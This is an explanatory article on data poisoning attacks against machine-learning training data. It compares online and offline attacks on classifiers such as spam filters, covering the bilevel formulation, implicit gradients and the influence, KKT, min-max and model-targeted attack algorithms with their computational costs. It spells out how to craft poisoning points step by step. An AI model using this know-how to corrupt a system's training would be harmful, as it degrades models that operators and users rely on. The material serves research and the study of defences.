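# Why online poisoning attacks on training data can be cheaper than offline ones, and when they are not

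## What online and offline poisoning attacks are

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples to a machine-learning system's training data, or alters existing ones, so that the operator trains a model that misbehaves. The attacker does not need access to the trained model or to the computer it runs on.

A spam filter, for example, learns from past mail which words and other features separate spam from legitimate messages, and its operator retrains it from time to time on new mail that users have labelled. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) describes how a spammer can exploit this retraining by sending spam padded with harmless words that often occur in legitimate email. When the operator retrains the filter on these messages, it learns to treat those words as signs of spam and becomes less accurate.

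A spammer who plans this can settle on a number of messages and work them all out together, or work out one message, see what it would do to the filter, and then work out the next. Some researchers hold that the second way is cheaper. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "cheaper" means and on how the filter learns.

### The training data and the learner

The clean set is the data the operator would have trained on without an attack. A poisoning point is a training example that the attacker has crafted or altered, and the poisoning budget is the number of such points the attacker may use. The budget is given as a count or a percentage, and papers calculate the percentage differently. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) divides by the number of clean examples, while *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*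 (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) divides by the total number of clean and poisoned examples. With 1,000 clean examples and 300 poisoning points, the budget is 30% by the first method and about 23% by the second.

A batch learner is a model that its operator trains once, on a complete and fixed dataset. A filter that the operator rebuilds every month from all the stored mail counts as a batch learner each time. The usual training rule is empirical risk minimisation. A loss function ℓ measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on an example with features x and label y, and training picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data:

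$$\theta_c = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y) + C\,R(\theta)$$

Here D_c is the clean set. The last term, the regulariser, penalises overly complicated models, and the constant C sets its weight. During an attack, the operator follows the same rule without knowing that the data is now D_c ∪ D_p, where D_p is the set of poisoning points.

Much of the theory concerns convex models, such as linear classifiers with a standard loss, where every local optimum is also a global one. An attacker who knows the data and the training rule can therefore predict quite precisely which model the operator will get. Neural networks are not convex, and the same data can lead to different models depending on how training starts and proceeds.

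### The attacker's problem

The attacker wants the trained model to do badly, but controls only the poisoning points. That makes the task an optimisation with another optimisation inside it, which researchers call a bilevel problem. In the form that Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, use, with the symbols adapted:

$$\max_{D_p}\ L(D_v,\theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ L(D_c\cup D_p,\theta)$$

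In the outer line, the attacker chooses the set of poisoning points that maximises the loss L on D_v, a validation set of ordinary examples that represents the data the model will meet in use. In the inner line, the operator obtains the model θ* by minimising the training loss on clean and poisoned data together. Lu and colleagues treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, a concept from economics in which a leader (here the attacker, who chooses the poisoning points) moves first and a follower (the operator, who trains the model) responds as well as it can.

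The poisoning points do not appear in the outer objective. They affect it only through the trained model, so to evaluate a candidate set exactly, the attacker has to work out the result of training on it. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still uses this formulation. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that heuristic attacks, which settle for a good set of points instead of the best one, have become appealing because the exact problem is hard to compute.

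### Two ways of choosing the points

An offline attack fixes the number of poisoning points in advance and optimises them as a set. Suppose the spammer chooses 100 messages against a filter trained on 10,000, a budget of 1%. The spammer drafts all 100, computes the filter that would result, adjusts the drafts together, and repeats until further changes no longer improve the attack. If 100 messages are too few, the spammer picks a larger number and optimises a new set.

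In an online attack, the attacker chooses the points one at a time, each based on the model obtained so far, and does not revise earlier ones. The spammer first computes the filter that clean mail alone would produce and looks for the single message that would be most useful against it. The spammer then adds that message to the training data, recomputes the filter, and repeats the search until the filter is bad enough.

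With this sequential method, the attacker chooses the first message as if no others were coming, and keeps it even if a different first message would have worked better with the other 99. An attack that always takes the best next step without planning later ones is called greedy. Online attacks do not have to be greedy, since an attacker can plan several steps ahead and still commit to one at a time.

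Both methods can address the same bilevel problem. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that an attacker with a given budget can solve it point by point, in small groups, or for all points at once. In the first two cases, the earlier poisoning points become part of the training data for the later ones. Their formulation also includes an intermediate case that the definitions above don't cover, in which an attacker chooses points one by one but must fix the total beforehand. The algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues is an example, since it finds one attack point per step but takes the poisoned fraction as an input that affects every step.

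### "Online" attacks and online learners

The literature also uses "online" in a second sense. An online learner is a model that changes as each new example or small batch arrives, such as a filter that adjusts slightly whenever a user marks a message as spam. Many papers call any attack on such a model an online attack, however the attacker picks the poisoned points. For instance, *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, a survey by Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), uses "online" for poisoning of data that arrives as a stream and "offline" for poisoning of fixed batches.

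An attack can use online-learning methods even when its victim learns offline. The attack by Suya and colleagues finds poisoning points one at a time, and its proof borrows from online convex optimisation, the mathematics of making a sequence of decisions when the losses arrive one by one. But the victim is a batch learner. Suya and colleagues say that the training data in their setting is fixed, unlike in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018), where the victim learns from a stream. Wang and Chaudhuri likewise note that Steinhardt and colleagues use an online-learning framework to generate poisoning points, but that the attack applies to offline learners.

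In the setting of Suya and colleagues, the "model obtained so far" exists only on the attacker's computer. The attacker simulates the training and assembles the points in order before the operator begins to train. The operator then trains once on the full set, so nothing the operator does affects the choice of points.

An attacker may have such feedback when the victim learns online. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider an attacker who watches the victim's model change and uses that to decide how to poison next. They argue that this could make the threat more severe than poisoning a batch. They distinguish their attacker, who does not know what data will arrive later, from a clairvoyant one, who knows all future examples, and they classify Wang and Chaudhuri's work as clairvoyant.

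Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the entire stream, including its order, and may alter up to a preset number of examples. One of their methods optimises a run of consecutive examples together. By the definitions above, this is close to an offline attack on an online learner, while Suya and colleagues' attack is an online attack on a batch learner. The table compares both with the KKT attack, an offline method that Koh and colleagues published in 2018. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations that hold at the solution of a constrained optimisation problem.

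| Attack | Victim | How the attacker chooses points | Number fixed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KKT attack | Batch learner | As a set | Yes |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Batch learner | One after another | Yes |
| Suya and colleagues | Batch learner | One after another | No |
| Wang and Chaudhuri | Online learner | By searching a stream known in full | Yes, as a maximum |
| Zhang and colleagues | Online learner | One after another, future data unknown | No, but each change has a price |

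From here on, "online attack" refers only to how the attacker chooses points, and "online learner" only to how the victim learns. A result about one needs further argument before it applies to the other. A batch learner with a convex loss ends up with the same model whatever the order of its data. For an online learner the order matters, as Wang and Chaudhuri stress, so a point's position in the stream can help or hurt the attacker.

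### What "efficient" can mean

Papers on poisoning call their attacks efficient for at least three different reasons.

Crafting cost is the amount of computation the attacker uses to produce the poisoning points, measured in processor time or number of training runs. This computation runs on the attacker's own machines, and the victim does not see it.

An attack is also harder to carry out if it needs more poisoning points to do a given amount of damage. Every extra spam message, for example, has to get into the training data and gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. But Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that a small number of very effective points tends to stand out from the clean data, and that an attacker may prefer a larger number of less conspicuous points where they are easy to add, such as when many sensors of the same make share one vulnerability.

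Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know or fix before starting, which can be the number of poisoning points, the future data, or a target model, meaning the parameters the attacker wants the victim's training to produce. The model-targeted attack of Suya and colleagues starts with a target model and looks for points that induce it. At each step, it takes the example with the largest loss difference, which is the current model's loss on that example minus the target model's loss. The attacker must therefore choose the target in advance, but not the number of points. The KKT attack requires both in advance, and Suya and colleagues report that its entire optimisation must be rerun whenever the number of points changes.

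An attack can be better than another on one of these measures and worse on a different one. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes a method for attacking particular groups of examples that avoids the full bilevel problem and runs faster, but does not reach the same success rate on every group. Similarly, an online attack could save the attacker from guessing a budget, but retraining the model after every point could offset that advantage. It could also use little computation but need more points than a jointly optimised set would.

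### What the attacker knows and wants

Most of this research assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the clean data, the type of model and the training procedure. Suya and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic in many situations. Steinhardt and colleagues defend the assumption, arguing that secrecy is a poor basis for security and that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details. Cinà and colleagues consider it useful for worst-case analysis. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) still makes the assumption and extends it to the model's parameters at every step of training, which covers attackers who change their aims while training runs. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data and the model but not the victim's defence.

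Both kinds of attack depend on the attacker having full knowledge, but the online attack depends on it at every step. If the attacker's simulated filter differs from the real one, the attacker chooses each new message based on a model that the operator will never have.

The second common assumption is that the attacker can add points but cannot modify or delete existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues observe that systems constantly take in new reviews, feedback and claims, whereas an attacker would have to break into the system to change stored data. In the strongest version, the added points may have any features and labels. Research on streams often drops this assumption. For example, Wang and Chaudhuri, and also Zhang and colleagues, let the attacker alter examples on their way to the learner.

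Attack goals differ mainly in which predictions the attacker wants to be wrong. An indiscriminate attack is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. For example, a spammer might make a filter so unreliable that people switch it off. A subpopulation attack is meant to cause errors on a defined group of examples, such as all mail from one company. A single-instance attack is meant to get one particular example misclassified, such as a message the spammer plans to send next week. Surveys often call the last two "targeted" attacks. That term is unrelated to "model-targeted", because a target model can encode any of the three goals. A backdoor attack, which recurs in work on large models, makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

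### The claim to test

The claim is that an attacker who chooses poisoning points in sequence can do the same damage to the same victim with fewer resources than one who fixes the number of points and optimises the whole set. This is three claims, one for each kind of resource, and published findings are mixed. Suya and colleagues describe the sequential approach as more flexible and report that it matches or beats the KKT attack on linear classifiers for the same number of points. Lu and colleagues write that generating points one by one quickly becomes computationally infeasible on deep models or large datasets, so they generate tens of thousands at once. These findings do not strictly contradict each other, because Suya and colleagues mostly count points on small convex models, while Lu and colleagues are concerned with computing time on large non-convex ones.

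Each part of the question needs different evidence. Analyzing what the algorithms compute at each step can show what determines the computation needed to craft an attack. Proofs that assume convexity can bound the number of points an online attack needs. They usually do this through the attack's regret, which is the total loss of a sequence of decisions minus that of the best single decision in hindsight. Experiments on linear classifiers can compare both kinds of attack on the same data with the same budget, and timing experiments can show whether online attacks also save time on neural networks. Studies of online learners test how much an attacker gains from a real victim's feedback. Evidence from deployed systems, including large language models, helps show whether attackers outside the laboratory have the knowledge and access that all the other comparisons assume.

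## Why optimising the whole poisoned set is expensive

To improve a set of poisoning points, an attacker has to know how a small change to each point would affect the trained model. For a spam filter, the obvious method is to alter one feature of one message, retrain the filter, measure the damage, and repeat for every other feature of every poisoned message. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested attacks on a version of the Enron spam dataset with 4,137 training messages and 5,116 word-count features. A budget of 3% allows 124 poisoned messages, which gives the attacker about 634,000 numbers to adjust. The attacker would have to retrain the filter once for each number just to learn whether to raise or lower it.

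In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) consider searches that treat training as a black box too demanding. Attackers instead calculate a gradient, which gives the effects of all the features at once. Much of the computation in an offline attack goes into calculating this gradient and having to recalculate it.

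### The gradient for one poisoning point

Suppose a poisoning point has features x̃ and label ỹ. A label cannot change gradually, so the attacker fixes it at the start and adjusts only the features. Let J(θ, x̃) be the operator's training objective on the clean and poisoned data together, which is the average loss over all N examples plus the regulariser. Training minimises J and produces the parameters θ*. Since the validation loss depends on x̃ only through θ*, the chain rule gives

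$$\nabla_{\tilde x}L(D_v,\theta^*)=\left(\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\tilde x}\right)^{\!\top} g,\qquad g=\nabla_\theta L(D_v,\theta^*)$$

The vector g is easy to compute because it is the average gradient of the loss over the validation examples. The other factor, ∂θ*/∂x̃, measures how far each trained parameter moves when the attacker changes each feature of the point. Lu and colleagues note that simple gradient methods that ignore this factor get a gradient of zero.

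The attacker can find ∂θ*/∂x̃ without retraining by using the fact that training has finished. At a minimum of J, the gradient with respect to the parameters is zero. If x̃ changes slightly, the parameters must shift so that the gradient is zero again, and therefore

$$H\,\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\tilde x}+\frac{1}{N}M=0,\qquad H=\nabla^2_\theta J,\qquad M=\frac{\partial^2\ell(\theta^*;\tilde x,\tilde y)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\tilde x}$$

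Solving this for ∂θ*/∂x̃ and substituting it into the chain rule gives the implicit gradient:

$$\nabla_{\tilde x}L(D_v,\theta^*)=-\frac{1}{N}\,M^{\top}H^{-1}g$$

Each factor has a fairly concrete meaning:

- The vector g is the direction in parameter space in which the validation loss rises fastest, so it is where the attacker would like to push the model.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. It measures how sharply the objective curves in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to flat directions, where a small push moves the parameters a long way.
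- M describes how a change in the point's features changes the push that this point exerts on the parameters.
- The factor 1/N is there because the point is only one of N examples. Koh and colleagues leave it out, which only rescales the attacker's step size.

We can check the formula on a model with a single parameter θ, loss ½(θ − x)² and no regulariser. Training then returns the average of the data. Here H = 1 and M = −1, so the formula gives g/N. This is correct, since moving one example by one unit moves the average by 1/N.

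The derivation assumes that J is smooth and that H has an inverse. Even some convex models don't satisfy both assumptions. The hinge loss, used in linear classifiers called support vector machines (SVMs), consists of straight pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The gradient therefore gives little information about where to move a point, so Koh and colleagues compute it using a smooth approximation of the hinge.

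### Working without the Hessian matrix

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. Computing and inverting it takes time proportional to p³, according to Muñoz-González and colleagues. A linear filter on the Enron data has about 5,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 26 million entries, which is manageable. The IMDB film-review dataset, which Koh and colleagues also attack, has 89,527 features. Its Hessian would have about 8 billion entries and take up 64 gigabytes at the usual eight bytes each. A language model with 100 million parameters, which is small by current standards, would have a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries.

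Attackers avoid the matrix because they only need the vector v = H⁻¹g, which is the solution of the linear system Hv = g. The conjugate gradient method solves such a system by successive approximation. It never looks at individual entries of H, and only requires the product of H with one vector at each step. The attacker can approximate such a product by comparing two ordinary gradients at slightly different parameters:

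$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla_\theta J(\theta^*+hv)-\nabla_\theta J(\theta^*)}{h}\quad\text{for small }h$$

The attacker can also compute a Hessian-vector product exactly, as *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) does, using steps that closely resemble the forward and backward passes of normal training. Either way, the product takes about as much computation as a few gradients, and the attacker stores a few vectors of length p instead of a p × p matrix.

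The vector v depends on the model and the validation data but not on any particular poisoning point. An attacker who optimises 124 messages together therefore solves the system once per round and uses the same v for all of them. The only remaining step for each message is to compute the product Mᵀv, which is comparatively fast.

The number of conjugate gradient steps is harder to control. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, fitted linear regressions to 100 examples and compared ten conjugate gradient steps with the exact inverse. The relative error was below 0.1% with 10 or 100 features, but about 8% with 500. When there are more features than examples, the objective is completely flat in some directions, which makes iterative solvers converge slowly. Neural networks usually have this problem because they tend to have far more parameters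 than training examples.

In the same study, Liao and colleagues measured how much of a poisoning attack's running time goes to solving the linear system. They replaced the Hessian solver in Lu and colleagues' joint attack on a small image-recognition network with KFAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately and inverts much smaller matrices. The running time fell from 21.5 to 6.2 hours, so the original solver must have taken at least about 70% of the total. The attack also became stronger, lowering accuracy by 3.4 percentage points instead of 2.0.

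The implicit gradient also requires training to have converged, because its derivation assumes a training gradient of exactly zero. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that training always stops before it converges exactly, and that the implicit gradient can be too imprecise if training stops early. They conclude that the method is impractical for neural networks, where training to high precision may take too much computation.

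### Unrolling the training steps

According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, early bilevel attacks only worked where the attacker could solve the inner training problem exactly. The back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues removes this requirement. It replaces the finished model with the model after T steps of gradient descent, and differentiates through those steps. With learning rate η, each step is

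$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t,\tilde x),\qquad t=0,\dots,T-1$$

The poisoning point has a small effect on every step, and each later step passes on the effects of the earlier ones. To add them all up, the attacker works backwards from the last step. The calculation starts with u = 0 and with v equal to the gradient of the validation loss at θ_T. For t = T − 1 down to 0, the attacker then computes

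$$u\leftarrow u-\frac{\eta}{N}M_t^{\top}v,\qquad v\leftarrow v-\eta H_t v$$

Here M_t and H_t are the same matrices as before, evaluated at θ_t. At the end, u is the gradient with respect to x̃. Both updates again use matrix-vector products, so the attacker does not have to form or invert a Hessian. If H hardly changes over the T steps, the accumulated terms approach H⁻¹g as T grows, and unrolling gives about the same answer as the implicit formula.

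The time this takes is proportional to T. Muñoz-González and colleagues used 200 steps for a small neural network and 80 to 100 for linear models in their spam and malware experiments. The backward pass needs the parameters from every step. For a network with 100 million parameters at four bytes each, storing them for 200 steps takes 80 gigabytes. The back-gradient attack avoids this by running the training in reverse and recovering each earlier set of parameters by adding back the gradient step. This requires extra gradient computations, and it only works if the attacker can retrace the training accurately. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that this is possible for gradient descent with a fixed step size and for stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

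A small T makes the gradient quick to compute but biased, because it ignores what would happen later in training. In MetaPoison, a 2020 attack on neural networks, the attacker takes only two training steps, updates the poisoning points, and repeats, according to Zheng and Li's *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*. A large T does not fully solve this. *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) showed in experiments on a different bilevel problem that gradients from unrolling became less accurate as the number of steps grew. The calculation multiplies more matrices together with each step, and the resulting gradients were sometimes several orders of magnitude too large.

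### The influence attack and its costs

The influence attack of Koh and colleagues puts the implicit gradient to work on a whole set of points. It is designed for an operator who removes suspicious-looking examples before training, for instance those that lie far from the centre of their class. The examples that would pass this filter form the feasible set. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Copy random training examples, flip their labels, and use them as the initial poisoning points.
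2. Train the model on the clean and poisoned data.
3. Solve Hv = g by conjugate gradient.
4. Move each poisoning point a small step along its gradient.
5. If a point has left the feasible set, replace it with the nearest point inside.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the attack no longer improves.

The model has to be retrained in every round because the gradient is valid only for the current model. A linear classifier trains quickly, and Koh and colleagues attribute the slowness of their attack to the linear system and step 5, both of which need a lot of computation in high dimensions. With a neural network, retraining can be the larger problem. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reset the model's parameters and retrain them every time they update the poisoning points.

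The number of variables is the budget times the number of features. For IMDB, a 3% budget means 750 reviews with 89,527 features each, or about 67 million numbers. Koh and colleagues prove that the attacker needs far fewer variables when the victim is a two-class SVM or logistic regression model. The attacker can produce the same model as any set of poisoning points by repeating just two distinct points, one per class, as often as necessary. The attacker still uses the full budget of 750 reviews but only has to optimise two of them, or about 179,000 numbers.

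The reason is easiest to see for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθᵀx). A point with positive loss contributes the gradient −yx, and a point with zero loss contributes nothing. Suppose 60 poisoning points with label +1 all have positive loss. Their gradients add up to −60 times their average, so 60 copies of the average have exactly the same effect on training. The theorem assumes a convex feasible set, in which any average of allowed points is also allowed. Logistic loss requires a longer argument, and the numbers of copies in the theorem may be fractional. Average word counts in text data are usually fractional too, so Koh and colleagues round the features at random afterwards, which makes the points somewhat less uniform.

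Even with two points, the attacker's problem is not convex. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021), in *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, the journal version of the same work, warn that the influence attack can get stuck in a poor local optimum even when the victim's loss is convex. An attacker can restart from other initial points, but each restart requires a full run. Koh and colleagues also repeat the attack with different proportions of the two classes, since the labels stay fixed, and with several step sizes.

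With neural networks, the victim's training has local optima of its own, so poisoning points that work against one trained network may fail against another. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) deals with this by resetting the simulated network after every few updates of the points. The points then still work when the operator trains from scratch, but the attacker has to do more training.

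Finally, each new budget requires a new run, because the best 100 messages are not necessarily among the best 200. This adds work, but not an enormous amount. If extra messages never weaken the attack, an attacker can find the smallest sufficient number between 1 and 1,000 in about ten runs by halving the range each time. Starting each run from the previous solution might reduce the work further.

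Several of these computational demands come from particular algorithms, and newer offline methods avoid some of them. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) adds a penalty for violating the training condition, so it doesn't need the inverse Hessian. The attack in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) targets models that predict how a robot's surroundings respond to its actions. Its computationally intensive first stage uses only first derivatives and took one to two hours on a single workstation. Lu and colleagues describe a third approach, gradient matching. The attacker keeps one model trained on clean data and searches for poisoning points whose gradient closely matches a harmful one. This avoids retraining during the search, but assumes that a gradient computed at the clean model remains a good guide as the poison changes the model.

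### The KKT attack

Koh and colleagues designed the KKT attack to avoid the influence attack's slow gradient calculations and poor local optima. The attacker first chooses a target model θ_t, and then only has to find points that would make training produce it.

To find candidate targets, Koh and colleagues add label-flipped copies of test examples to the clean data and train a model on the mixture. The model should do badly on test data because it has learned from wrong labels, but it should still fit the clean data reasonably well. This matters because a small share of poisoning points cannot produce a model that fits the clean data very badly. By varying which examples they flip and how many copies they add, they get a range of candidates, some more ambitious than others.

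For each candidate, the attacker then uses the optimality condition. The target is the result of training if the gradients of the clean data, the regulariser and the poisoning points add up to zero at θ_t. The clean data and the regulariser contribute a fixed vector g_c, which the attacker computes once. With hinge loss and two distinct poisoning points, x̃₊ in the positive class and x̃₋ in the negative class, the task is

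$$\min_{\tilde x_+,\,\tilde x_-}\ \left\|\,g_c-\varepsilon_+\tilde x_+ +\varepsilon_-\tilde x_-\right\|^2\qquad\text{with}\quad \varepsilon_+ +\varepsilon_-=\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the poisoning budget as a share of the clean set, and ε₊ and ε₋ are the shares for each class. Both points must lie in the feasible set and on the side of the margin where the hinge loss has a nonzero gradient. If the minimum is zero, the poisoning points exactly cancel g_c, and the operator's training will produce θ_t. If it is greater than zero, the operator will get a different model, which may still be harmful. Koh and colleagues found that attacks that missed an ambitious target sometimes did more damage than attacks that reached a modest one.

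For fixed ε₊ and ε₋, the expression inside the norm is linear in the two points, so the problem is convex and standard software finds the global optimum without computing a Hessian or retraining during the search. The attacker has to repeat this for different splits of the budget and for every candidate target. On Enron, Koh and colleagues used 48 candidates and seven splits, or 336 small problems. The attack still took seconds to do the damage that took the influence attack hours.

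The KKT attack still requires knowing the budget in advance because ε is part of the equation. The poisoning points together have to cancel g_c, so the gradient each one must contribute depends on how many there are. With a larger budget, the same target requires different points, and the attacker has to solve all the problems again. A larger budget may also make more ambitious targets achievable.

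For losses in general, Koh and colleagues describe the same minimisation as non-convex. Logistic loss shows why. A positive example with features x contributes the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_t;x,+1)=-\frac{x}{1+e^{\theta_t^{\top}x}}$$

The hinge loss gives every point inside the margin the same weight, but here the weight depends on x. As a point moves further into the region that the target model already classifies as positive, x grows while the fraction shrinks, and eventually the point has almost no effect on training. Because the weight depends on x, the expression inside the norm is no longer linear in the poisoning points, and the squared norm is generally not convex. The attacker can still use gradient descent without the inverse Hessian, but may end up with a poor solution and not know it.

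The method is harder to extend to other victim models. The number of ways to split the budget grows quickly with the number of classes, and Koh and colleagues say a grid search soon becomes infeasible. For neural networks, Lu and colleagues argue that good target parameters are hard to find because label flipping seems to do little damage to non-convex models. Even if the gradient is zero at the target, training may end elsewhere, since a neural network's training objective can have many such points.

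### Bilevel attacks that craft points one by one

A bilevel attack can optimise its points one at a time. Muñoz-González and colleagues start from the bilevel problem for a whole set of points but simplify it to a single point at a time, as several earlier attacks had done. For larger sets, they suggest going through the points repeatedly and improving each one while the others stay fixed. Such an attack isn't online, because it revises earlier points, but it doesn't optimise them jointly either. The attack in *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2022) is called online, but it uses implicit differentiation to approximate a bilevel problem that is NP-hard to solve exactly.

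When an attacker uses bilevel gradients, crafting points one at a time usually takes more computation than optimising them together. Suppose each point needs 50 updates and the attacker retrains the model after every update. Crafting 60 points one after another takes 3,000 training runs. A joint attack that also converges in 50 rounds takes 50 runs, because all 60 points share the retrained model and the solution of Hv = g in each round. The joint attack may need more rounds, but it would lose its advantage only if it needed 60 times as many. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues optimise a batch of points simultaneously to reduce the computational burden.

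This also explains why Lu and colleagues say that sequential attacks become infeasible on deep models. Their objection applies to methods that compute a series of bilevel gradients, with the retraining these involve, for every point. An online attack can save computation only if it has a less computationally demanding way to choose the next point.

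## What choosing one point at a time saves

Steinhardt et al. and Suya et al. both found a way to choose the next point that takes less computation. Their attacks hold the current model fixed, search for an example that it handles badly, add that example to the poisoning set, and then update the model. The search ignores how the new point will change the parameters, so the attacker doesn't need the inverse Hessian or the unrolled training steps of a bilevel gradient. But the attacker has to update the model after every point.

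### The min-max attack

The 2017 attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which later papers call the min-max attack, replaces the attacker's objective with a more convenient one. Instead of the loss on validation data, the attacker maximises the same loss that the operator minimises, which is the training loss over clean and poisoned data together:

$$M=\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c\cup D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

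Here n is the number of clean examples, F is the feasible set (the examples that pass the operator's filter), and the attacker adds εn points.

This objective is only an approximation, because it also counts the loss on the poisoning points. An attacker can raise it with points that the model fails to fit, even if the model still works well on clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues expect the approximation to be fairly close when the model fits the poisoned points. Suya and colleagues point out that the attack is also limited to indiscriminate goals.

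The next step is to reverse the order of the minimum and the maximum. This gives an upper bound on M, namely the lowest value that the following function takes for any θ:

$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

The maximum now applies to a fixed model. A fixed model's loss on the poisoned set is a sum with one term per point, and no point affects another point's term. The worst possible set therefore consists of copies of the single worst point, and the attacker only has to search for one point at a time. The algorithm works like this:

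1. Start with all parameters at zero.
2. Find the example in F with the highest loss under the current model, and add it to the poisoning set.
3. Add up the average gradient on the clean data and ε times the gradient on the new example, and move the parameters one step in the opposite direction.
4. Return to step 2 until the set contains εn points.

The attacker never trains a model to completion in this loop. Each point takes one search and one pass over the clean data. For the Enron spam data with a 3% budget, this means 124 searches and 124 passes, which is not an unusual number of passes for a single training run by gradient descent.

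How long a search takes depends on the data. With hinge loss, the worst example is the one that minimises yθᵀx, so the attacker solves one small problem for each label and keeps the better result. For image data, this is a routine quadratic program. For text, word counts must be whole numbers, which makes it an integer program that can take a lot of computation. Steinhardt and colleagues used a commercial solver to find approximate solutions for Enron, but the IMDB reviews were too large even for that, so they allowed fractional word counts and randomly rounded the results.

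Step 3 uses ε, so a larger budget changes the model from the first step onwards, and the later searches return different points. An attacker who wants 248 messages instead of 124 therefore can't continue the earlier run.

The attacker can choose points one at a time only if the points affect one another solely through the model. Steinhardt and colleagues also study a filter that removes examples far from their class average, which the operator computes from data that already contains the poison. A group of poisoning points can shift this average and so make themselves look normal, which means the attacker has to choose them jointly. For a two-class SVM, Steinhardt and colleagues show that the best attack needs at most four distinct points. They find these points by solving a small convex problem for each of many randomly chosen weightings of the four.

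### The algorithm of Suya and colleagues

Suya and colleagues replace the highest loss with the largest loss difference from a target model, which makes the method usable for any goal that a target model can express. Let θ_p be the target model and θ_k the model trained on the clean data and the first k poisoning points. The attacker repeats three steps:

1. Train θ_k on the clean data and the k points found so far. In the first round there are none.
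2. Find the example (x*, y*) with the largest loss difference:

$$(x^*,y^*)=\arg\max_{(x,y)}\ \big[\ell(\theta_k;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\big]$$

3. Add this example to the poisoning set, and stop if the stopping rule holds.

The stopping rule can be a maximum number of points, a required accuracy, or a threshold for the largest loss difference. Suya and colleagues mostly use the threshold. Once the attack reaches it, the current model's loss on any possible example exceeds the target model's by at most the threshold.

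This moves the model towards the target because training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss. On clean data alone, the target model has a higher total loss than the clean model, so the operator would not normally get it. Each added example on which the current model does worse than the target reduces the target's disadvantage against that model. After retraining, the new model fits that example better, and the attacker looks for another on which the new model still does worse than the target. The min-max attack might choose an example that both models get badly wrong, but this would not help, because it adds about the same amount to both totals.

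During the search in step 2, both θ_k and θ_p are fixed. If the attacker uses gradients to search, the gradient is simply

$$\nabla_x\ell(\theta_k;x,y)-\nabla_x\ell(\theta_p;x,y)$$

When the attacker chooses one point at a time, the gradient used to search for each point does not contain the factor ∂θ*/∂x̃, which takes a lot of computation in an offline bilevel attack. The attacker can also try both labels in each search, which the influence attack can't do.

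With hinge loss the search is particularly easy. As long as there is an example on which the current model does worse than the target, the attacker can find the largest loss difference for label y by maximising

$$\min\big\{\,1-y\,\theta_k^{\top}x,\ \ y\,(\theta_p-\theta_k)^{\top}x\,\big\}$$

Both expressions are linear in x. If each feature has a fixed range, such as a pixel value between 0 and 1, the search is a linear program, and standard software finds the global optimum. With logistic loss, the search is not convex. Suya and colleagues use Adam, a common gradient-based optimiser, and restart it from random points, so they can't be sure of finding the largest loss difference. They still consider this search much easier than the corresponding KKT problem.

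### Smaller searches and shorter retraining

Each search involves only one point's variables. In MNIST 1–7, a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens, each image has 784 pixels. Suya and colleagues used 6,192 poisoning points in their most ambitious attack on an SVM trained on this dataset. Optimising all of those points at once, each with its own pixel values, would involve about 4.9 million variables.

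For this kind of model, however, an offline attacker can avoid most of that by using the two-point theorem of Koh and colleagues, which leaves only 1,568 numbers to optimise. The online search is then half the size of the joint one. The difference is likely to be much greater with neural networks or many classes, where the theorem doesn't apply.

Suya and colleagues acknowledge that fully retraining the model after every point may seem slow. They suggest using online gradient descent instead, which adjusts the parameters only slightly after each point and, according to the theory they cite, performs equally well in the long run. The min-max attack already works similarly, taking one gradient step per point.

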